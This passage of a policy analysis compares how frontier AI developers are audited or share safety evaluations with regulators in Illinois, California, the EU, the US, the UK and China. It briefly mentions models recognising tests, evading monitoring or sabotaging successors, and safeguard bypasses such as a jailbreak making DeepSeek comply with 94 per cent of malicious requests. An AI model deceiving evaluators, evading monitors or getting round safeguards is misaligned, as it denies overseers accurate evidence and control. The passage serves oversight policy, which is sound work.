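From 1 January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require each large frontier developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with the California and New York laws and parts of the EU's AI Act, which mostly rely on documents that developers write about themselves.

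This audit tests compliance, so its value depends on what the company promised. If the framework is vague, an auditor has little to check and a state has little to enforce. The auditor also has to know which promises the audit covers. At OpenAI, an auditor would probably start with the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote with such laws in mind, rather than the Preparedness Framework.

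A yearly audit is also slow for this industry. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and Astra in September. An audit at the end of that year would have covered both releases, but too late to affect either. The auditor could still find that a company habitually skipped tests, which matters for the next model. Employees might help uncover this, since the Act also strengthens companies' internal whistleblower channels, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

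How much the Illinois government learns from an audit will depend on whether it receives the auditor's full report. The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists requirements on access, reporting, retention and publication but doesn't name a recipient for the report. If the state receives only a published summary, it will learn no more from the audit than the public does.

### California: rules for auditors, but no required audits

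Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. Neither requires a frontier developer to undergo an audit, despite the headline of CBS News' report, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The report quotes Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the laws, as saying that the state could not expect industry "to simply grade its own homework".

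SB 813 lets California officially designate auditors with proven expertise in AI risk as "independent verification organizations". The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and criteria (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants must describe their qualifications and proposed methods. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending a designation, for example after a conflict of interest or a lapse in cybersecurity. But the law expressly does not require developers to engage one of these organisations or undergo an audit.

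Each designated organisation must report to the agency and the Legislature every year, starting at least 12 months after its designation. The report covers the organisation's methods and any changes to its governance, funding or application details. It does not have to include what the organisation found at any company, so legislators may not learn from it whether a particular model is dangerous.

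AB 1405 regulates the wider market. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct covered audits. The public can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors must give their reports to the companies they audit.

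SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, a laboratory that only measures how well a model can hack would probably not need to register. The registry would then do little to improve the capability tests that officials most need.

A developer might commission an audit voluntarily. Under SB 813, an audit done to an identified standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, so a company that expects to be sued has a reason to want a good one. A company has less reason to ask for an audit if it has problems to hide. The recommendations that California published in November would go further and require independent testing.

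### The Code of Practice: outside testing, with two exceptions

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to have independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. Signatories must give the evaluators adequate access, information and time. The evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience in testing models and suitable information security.

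One exception is for "similarly safe or safer" models. The other applies if a signatory searches early but finds no one qualified, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. The signatory must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

A company has to plan ahead to follow this rule. If the developer of the hypothetical Model A kept a call open for 20 business days and then gave the evaluators another 20 to work, it would need eight weeks. For a release on 1 June 2027, it would have to publish the call by 6 April, ignoring public holidays and time spent negotiating the contract, so it could not honestly claim to have searched early if it started in May.

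After release, signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version of the model and to a version with the fewest safeguards, so that outsiders can find problems the company's chosen testers missed. The exemption for similarly safe or safer models applies here too.

### How a finding reaches a regulator, or doesn't

Imagine that an outsider discovers that a company skipped a promised cyber test before its staff began using an unreleased model widely.

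| Route | Who chooses the outsider | What a government gets |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | The developer | What the Act's reporting and publication rules require |
| Audit under California's new laws | The developer, if it wants an audit | Nothing about the finding, unless someone passes it on |
| Evaluation under the Code | The developer | The evaluator's report, attached to the Model Report, as far as confidentiality and the evaluator's publication rights allow |

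If a company skips a test it promised to run, an Illinois auditor should catch the omission, because the auditor's job is to check whether the company kept its promises. Under the Code, an evaluator hired to test the released model might never learn that the test was skipped. A Californian auditor who found the omission would tell the company, which could fix the problem quietly or do nothing.

Even if an auditor finds the problem, the government may not learn of it. The contract might limit the auditor to released models or forbid it to disclose anything about unreleased ones. A summary might reduce the finding to "one departure from testing procedure, since corrected", without telling an official that staff used a potentially dangerous model without the test. A company that considers its auditor too strict can hire another the following year, and other auditors will see that strictness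 can lose them clients. An authority that receives the full finding may still decide not to act. The European Commission, for example, can use an evaluator's report as a reason to demand more information or test the model, but no rule requires it to.

### How much access evaluators have had

Outside testers have often gotten access to a model only shortly before its release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had access to an early version of OpenAI's o3 for about three weeks before o3 was released in April 2025. That is enough time to run many tests, but not to understand how the company trained and monitored the model.

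Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why tests of the final version are insufficient. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use, as on the model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested, which makes its good behaviour weaker evidence. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo presses its argument a little hard, since it wants to do the work it recommends, but the incident's timeline supports it.

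Outside reviewers got considerably more access in 2026. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on catastrophic risk from models automating research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it had access to a version of the report with five passages left out of the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR published both its original review and an updated one covering changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report, so readers can see how METR's opinion changed along with the company's argument.

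Officials can use this kind of review to learn whether a company's reasoning is sound and whether the redacted passages matter. But the review depends heavily on the company's honesty, because the reviewer mostly sees evidence that the company selected.

In a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR examined the risk that AI agents inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, all four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions. Regulators should want such a statement in every outside report, because redactions may hide the main evidence as well as trade secrets.

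These examples probably make access look better than it usually is, because testers who are refused access have little to publish.

### Evaluators embedded in companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for an extended period, with employee-like access to its internal models, systems, staff and documents. They can act as auditors and evaluators at once. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. For example, if a company claimed that its monitoring would catch a model trying to sabotage its successor, the evaluators could read the monitoring code, ask engineers about past alerts, and test whether a model could evade the monitoring.

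On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The company was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

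OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four evaluators.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers; will publish some findings |
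| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no payment |

The subjects are well chosen, and two of them concern OpenAI's own tests and monitoring, which outsiders have rarely been able to examine. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Apollo's access includes training data, flagged behaviours and some unreleased models. But the terms are more restrictive than Altman's pledge suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request.

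Apollo's access covers agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not simply because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI selects them. Evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

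The rule on publishing what employees say could matter even more. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitoring system for a week. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, perhaps from the logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from an employee's mistakes, but it also gives the company some control over whether some of the evidence against it is published.

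Employees may also have become more cautious, and an embedded evaluator learns less if staff are afraid to talk. Before the agreements, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed their account.

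Mowshowitz concludes that the pilots are welcome and may satisfy the voluntary accord that OpenAI signed at the White House in September, but fall short of Altman's pledge. That seems right. In response to critics, OpenAI noted that no standards exist yet for this work and said it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

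Under the published terms described here, no findings go directly to a government. OpenAI can request redactions before Transluce publishes, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The European Commission or California's attorney general could try to demand that report, and they know what to ask for because Transluce has published the terms. If they don't obtain it, the findings about unreleased models, which may be the most important, could stay with the board.

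The AI Office has begun to consider what good terms would look like. On 27 November, the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027. Topics include what access evaluators should have to internal-only models and incident records, when a company may redact or delay a report, and whether a regulator should grade evaluators. The workshop will not create a legal duty, but the AI Act requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art. If embedded evaluation becomes normal practice, a company that refuses it may therefore eventually have to explain why its own methods are good enough.

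### Whether paid auditors can be independent

An auditor that depends on a developer for income has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Anthropic, for example, pays Accenture directly for the evaluation, and the two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the laboratories they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet. Anthropic's own criteria for independence rule out holding equity in the company being evaluated.

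SB 813 is milder, allowing an assessed company to pay a designated organisation at reasonable market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This would prevent a company from paying a bonus for a good report, but an auditor could still be lenient in the hope of getting next year's contract. AB 1405 bans auditors from seeking a job with the company during the audit, and from taking on an audit if a financial or business relationship could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. California will have to rely mostly on complaints and investigations to find out whether auditors follow these rules.

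Auditors could also refuse payment, as Transluce has done for its pilot. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but Transluce still needs OpenAI to permit further access and agree to the next assessment. Nonprofits also need funding, and few donors could pay for regular checks of every large developer. The AI Office's workshop may discuss rotating individual evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods. Both would weaken personal ties, though rotation slows the work when a new evaluator needs weeks to learn how a company's systems work.

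A regulator could assign the auditor, rather than letting the developer choose one, and charge the developer a fee to cover the cost. The auditor would then have to please the regulator to get more work. None of the laws discussed here does this, but assigning auditors would probably improve the Illinois audits more than another rule about conflicts of interest.

The government could also evaluate the models itself. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, suggests this could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to assess. The British AI Security Institute shows that a state body can test frontier models well, at least when developers cooperate. But a government assessor may face political pressure to go easy on valuable domestic companies, and it has to compete with them for staff.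 Private evaluators already have some of the people and methods a government would need, so having a regulator choose and supervise them seems the quicker improvement.

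## Voluntary disclosure to the US federal and UK governments

For just under 15 months, the US federal government legally required developers to hand over test results. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president gather information from industry for national defence. The order applied to companies training, or intending to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. For a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

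A covered company had to report its training plans, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The developer of the hypothetical Model B, which was trained with 1.8 × 10^26 operations, would have had to report regardless of its revenue. The developer of Model A would have had to report only if it had trained the model mainly on biological sequences.

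In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring companies to declare each quarter any covered training planned for the next six months. The department would then have sent questions, which the companies would have had 30 days to answer. Officials could have asked about a model long before its release, whereas the EU's Model Report can arrive on release day.

The department never finalised the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, lists it as defunct. He could end the duty on his own because it rested on a presidential order, whereas the California Legislature would have to pass a new law to repeal SB 53.

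As of early December 2026, no US federal law requires developers in general to give the government their risk evaluations. Federal investigators can demand records from particular companies, but everything else the government receives depends on promises and agreements.

### What companies have promised to share

| Commitment | Companies | Promise about governments |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 at first, 16 a year later | Work toward sharing information on dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards |
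| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first, later 20 | Share details too sensitive to publish with trusted actors, including home governments, "as appropriate" |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework, February 2025 | Any developer that chooses to take part | Answer a questionnaire, which the OECD publishes |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 | None |

The 2023 commitments use the phrase "work toward", so a company could honour the promise by joining a discussion group. The same companies made a firmer promise to the public to publish a report on each significant new model, including its safety evaluations. That promise covered dangerous capabilities only as far as a company thought it responsible to disclose them.

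The Seoul commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit, come closer to a promise to share evaluation results. They cover the details that a company leaves out of its public documents, which it would share with its home government or a body that government appoints. For OpenAI and Google, that is the US government, so neither company clearly promised the British government anything, although Britain co-hosted the summit. The words "as appropriate" also let each company decide what to send.

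The G7's 2023 code of conduct encourages AI developers to share evaluation reports with governments where appropriate. Companies report on whether they follow the code by answering an OECD questionnaire about how they identify risks, test their models and handle incidents. The answers describe general practice rather than the results for a particular model, and governments read the same published answers as everyone else. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, in spring 2025.

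President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the newest commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Each company agreed to four layers of control: internal monitoring of its models, a team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. The clauses quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) contain no promise to send these reports to the government.

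The companies will also write their own standards. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. The plan to set standards together carries a legal risk. Plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

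CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the signatory companies agreed with the administration's AI task force to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance by then. The government will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but not necessarily what the auditor finds.

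### The June order and its confidential framework

The administration had set up a more useful channel four months before the accord. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and its text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA). The process has three steps:

- Officials develop classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the NSA's director uses them to decide which models are "covered frontier models".
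- A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences early.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a company could offer only two days. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be weeks before the public does. The order also concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that was exceptionally good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not qualify as covered.

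This part of the order does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The White House had earlier considered a 90-day review, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*.

The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the framework, but it did not release the document or the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). A month later the framework was still confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* adds that neither side has to publish the results or disclose that a company took part. Outsiders know that Astra went through the process only because Altman said so, calling it "productive".

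The good reasons for keeping the test questions secret don't apply to the names of participating companies or the length of each review. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has asked the White House to release the framework.

### Testing by agreement

The Commerce Department's testing centre, recently renamed from CAISI to CAISSI, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It signed the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, a month before the administration's June order. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) overlooks the centre's work when it describes the order as the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier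 models before deployment.

*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agreements let evaluators test a model both before and after its release, and that developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from several agencies can take part, and some of the work can be done in classified settings. Classified settings matter most for nuclear and some biological risks, where the test questions may be secret and a company's staff might not be allowed to see them. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations.

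Britain's AI Security Institute works on a similar basis. It grew out of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where leading companies agreed that governments should test their models before release. The British government signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but these are not legally binding.

| | CAISSI agreements | June order's framework | UK AI Security Institute |
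|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Models, often with fewer safeguards | Models that the NSA designates as covered | Models, including some unreleased ones |
| Timing | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Agreed with each company |
| Publication | No public rule | Neither side has to publish | The Institute publishes selected results |
| Legal penalty for declining | None | None | None |

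The detailed terms are mostly private, so it is unclear how much control a company has over what either institute publishes. The two institutes published joint reports on models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024. But 40 evaluations have produced far fewer public reports, and readers cannot tell whether the rest went unpublished because of security concerns, a company's objection or a lack of staff time.

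The Institute's 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview, with its 3 network takeovers in 10 attempts and its average of 22 of 32 steps, illustrates what access is worth. Since the three successful attempts must have completed all 32 steps, the seven failures averaged

(10 × 22 − 3 × 32) / 7 ≈ 18 steps.

Even when the model failed, it therefore got more than halfway on average. An official who read only "3 out of 10" in a company's summary would miss this.

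Ten attempts is a small sample, so three successes are statistically compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. With less access, the Institute might have missed the result altogether. If the true rate is 30 per cent, a tester who can make only three attempts has a 0.7^3 ≈ 34 per cent chance of seeing no takeover, and might report that the model could not carry one out. The number of attempts depends on the tester's time and computing power, which the company partly controls.

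### What happens to a company that declines

No law requires companies to take part in any of these arrangements. But Mondaq's legal commentators suspect that the June framework is close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stayed out could attract national security scrutiny and damage its reputation.

Events that month gave companies reason to agree. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their launch. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was but complied, and both models went offline worldwide for nearly three weeks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve"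 Fable 5.

Anthropic already had an agreement with the department's own testing centre, and on the public evidence it was not being punished for refusing a test. The episode showed that the government could take a model off the market without any AI law, using powers it already had. The Geek's *Claude Fable 5 возвращается*, a Russian report that relays Politico, adds that the department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to cooperate on future releases and to report malicious activity. If that is right, the company promised disclosure under heavy pressure, and the promise was voluntary only in a loose sense.

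OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners after a similar government request. It warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default". Hashim and colleagues describe the administration's current approach as effectively a licensing regime. That seems a little strong, since the June order rules out licensing and nobody has shown that every release needs approval. But the distinction would make little practical difference to a company whose model had just spent three weeks offline.

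A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot really decline government testing. In September 2025 the American centre downloaded and evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When the centre used a common method for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models used for comparison. Officials can also buy access to a closed model after its release, but only with all of its safeguards in place, and they cannot see how the company trained it.

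### Whether companies have kept their promises

The most careful scoring of the 2023 White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which Jennifer Wang and colleagues published in August 2025. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and graded all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

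A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would also get one. This limit is more serious for disclosure to governments, because the rubric could not credit a company for privately giving officials all its test results unless someone had said so publicly. The study is therefore weak evidence of what governments received, though it is good evidence of how open companies were with the public. It also describes companies as they were more than a year ago.

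A newer scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, graded eight companies on their overall safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or lower. The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, and its expert panel used judgement as well as indicators, so the grades are not comparable with Wang and colleagues' percentages. Still, there was a wide gap between the leading companies and the rest on both scorecards.

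The Seoul commitments are simpler to check because they required each company to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. In December 2025, METR counted 12 companies with such a framework, though 20 had signed the commitments.

Early British experience was also discouraging. In April 2024, five months after Bletchley Park, Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta had not given the Institute access to their next models before release. Access later became much better, as the Mythos test shows, but companies granted it voluntarily, once the Institute had become good enough to be useful to them.

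### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation of a broken promise concerns Google, which released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Google published a short model card about three weeks later, but didn't give fuller details of the safety tests until the end of April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments.

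When journalists asked about the missing report in April, Google said the March version was experimental. That defence is weak, because anyone could use the model, and calling it experimental did not reduce its risks. If the defence worked, a company could postpone its report on any model indefinitely by calling the release a trial.

Google replied to the letter that it had kept its commitments and that the UK Institute was among the outside bodies that had tested the model. But Google told Time magazine that it had shared the model with the Institute only after the March release. The Seoul text sets no deadline for either the report or the sharing, so Google may have complied with its wording. It is much harder to argue that Google complied with the text's purpose, because a government that receives a model after its public release cannot warn anyone in advance.

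The parliamentarians could only write a letter, and Google faced no fine, because no British law applied. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party had promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the aim more cautiously. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have introduced such a bill. The AI Security Institute therefore has no statutory power to make companies provide models or documents or answer questions, and Google could have refused its tests.

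### Depth against permanence

Supporters of the voluntary approach argue that it gives governments a better technical understanding than any filing would. The evidence so far supports them, since the British and American institutes work with versions of a model that the public never sees, while Cal OES gets only a summary. A company may also be more open with testers who cannot fine it, and it gets free expert advice in return.

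However, much of that depth does not depend on the arrangement being voluntary. The European Commission can demand the same access, though it is not known to have done so. The British Institute knows more because it has experienced staff and good relations with the laboratories. A legal duty would not take either away, though it might make the companies' lawyers more cautious about informal conversations.

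A weakness of the voluntary approach is that either side can end it. A company can stop cooperating when a test is likely to embarrass it, or choose which government to work with. Anthropic let the British test Mythos while the European Commission spent months asking for access. The American government could also lose interest. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that CAISI has no permanent legal standing. A CAISI director who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI was forced out after four days, reportedly because the White House worried about his ties to Anthropic. An institute that depends on political favour may find it hard to publish unwelcome results about a company the government favours, or reassuring results about one it dislikes.

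Several bills in Congress would make the testing mandatory. Under the discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before any deployment, including internal use. The testing would therefore cover the unreleased models that matter most. But most of the draft's provisions would take effect only after 18 months, when those models would be at least a generation old.

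The American AI Security Act, a narrower bill introduced on 10 November, stays closer to the June order. It would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information on their training, safety tests and deployment plans. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days for its review and could extend it by another 30. If the government missed the deadline, the company could release the model anyway. This protects developers from endless delay, but an understaffed agency would let models through by default.

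Neither bill is close to becoming law. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections and want to act on AI, but the form of that effort is still unclear, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump would also have to sign a bill, or Congress would have to override his veto.

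## Filing with regulators in China and South Korea

Developers can refuse to let the British or American institute test their models, but China requires them to send its internet regulator an assessment of a chatbot before offering it to the public. South Korea's AI Basic Act also requires filing, but only for the largest models, and the fines are very small.

### From assessment to launch in China

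China's rules are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA, 2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China and several ministries issued in July 2023. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but not to research and development or to business tools that the public cannot use.

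Article 17 requires a security assessment for any service with a "public opinion nature" or the capacity for "social mobilization", in Mondaq's translation. In practice this includes nearly every public chatbot, even one based on a model far smaller than the hypothetical Model A. A laboratory that used Model B only for its own research would not need an assessment.

The procedure has five steps:

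1. The provider assesses its training data, model and safety measures, or hires someone to do it.
2. It sends the assessment report to the Cyberspace Administration's provincial office, along with its test questions and its list of blocked keywords.
3. Officials review the file and put their own questions to the model.
4. If the provincial and national offices are satisfied, the service receives a filing number and can launch.
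5. The provider keeps its tests up to date and repeats the assessment after important changes to the model.

AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, a Chinese technical document from February 2024, requires submitting the report with the filing. An app that only connects to a model already on file goes through a simpler local registration.

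Legally this is a filing, not a licence, and the Interim Measures do not list grounds for refusal. But officials can withhold the filing number, which has much the same effect as refusing a licence. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that one company's model failed the first round of testing for reasons the company did not understand. Its staff asked other companies what might be wrong and adjusted the model, which passed the second time. The process took months.

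The authorities can also inspect a service after launch. Article 19 requires the provider to explain the source, size and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work, and to give officials technical help. Cal OES has no similar power over the companies that send it summaries. If a provider breaks the Measures and no other law sets the penalty, officials can issue a warning or order a correction, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the breach is serious.

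### The test questions and the pass marks

Since 1 November 2025, the main benchmark for the assessment has been a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). It sets minimum sizes for the provider's question banks and for the samples testers draw from them.

| What the provider tests | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
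|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Not applicable | 4,000 items checked by hand and 10% of the data checked by software, for each type of data | 96% acceptable by hand, 98% by software |
| The model's answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

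The body of the standard requires the 90 per cent mark, while the sample sizes and the other marks in the table come from an appendix of reference methods. An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Testers judge the model's output before any external filtering, so a provider cannot pass just by adding a strict filter to a bad model.

The requirement in the last row of the table prevents a provider from passing by making its model refuse everything sensitive. The subjects of the questions in that row include China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so the model has to discuss such subjects and give acceptable answers.

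The pass marks are averages across all the risks, which leaves a gap. Suppose that a provider's question banks meet only the minimum sizes. The promotion of terrorism or extremism is one of the 31 risks, so it needs 50 of the 2,000 general questions and 20 of the 500 that the model should refuse. If the model failed every one of these and handled everything else perfectly, its scores on the full banks would be

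(2,000 − 50) / 2,000 = 97.5 per cent and (500 − 20) / 500 = 96 per cent.

It would pass both tests, though officials would probably notice when they questioned the model themselves. A pass under the standard does not show that a model is safe on any particular risk. The provider also writes the questions and can make them easy.

One advantage of the file over the EU's Model Report is that the Chinese regulator gets the question bank itself. The AI Office gets a description of each evaluation and as few as five samples, unless it asks for more.

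### Mostly content, not catastrophe

The 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert the state, separatism, pornography and harmful falsehoods. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and breaches of privacy. The last two are inaccurate answers and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

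None of the 31 names weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. A provider could include some questions on these subjects under broader headings. For example, a request for bomb-making instructions might come under terrorism, and a request for malware under content that other laws prohibit. But the test would still measure whether the model gives a forbidden answer, not what it is able to do. A model that could break into a hardened browser, as GPT-6 Astra did, would pass if it declined to discuss the subject. The standard also requires providers to check for hidden backdoors and guard against malicious inputs, but these measures protect the model from attack and don't test whether it could carry out attacks itself.

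The 2024 technical document went slightly further by telling providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that could deceive humans or copy itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It set no test for any of these risks. The 2025 standard has much more detail on training data and assessment methods, but its requirements do not repeat this passage, so it requires less on the risks that matter most for frontier models.

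Chinese officials know about these risks. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025 under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance, discusses loss of control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But the framework is non-binding and adds no test to the filing procedure. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, commit the state to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks but do not specify what developers must test. Leading Chinese laboratories may well test for dangerous capabilities voluntarily, but the 2025 standard gives them no reason to include the results in their filings.

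### What is known about enforcement in China

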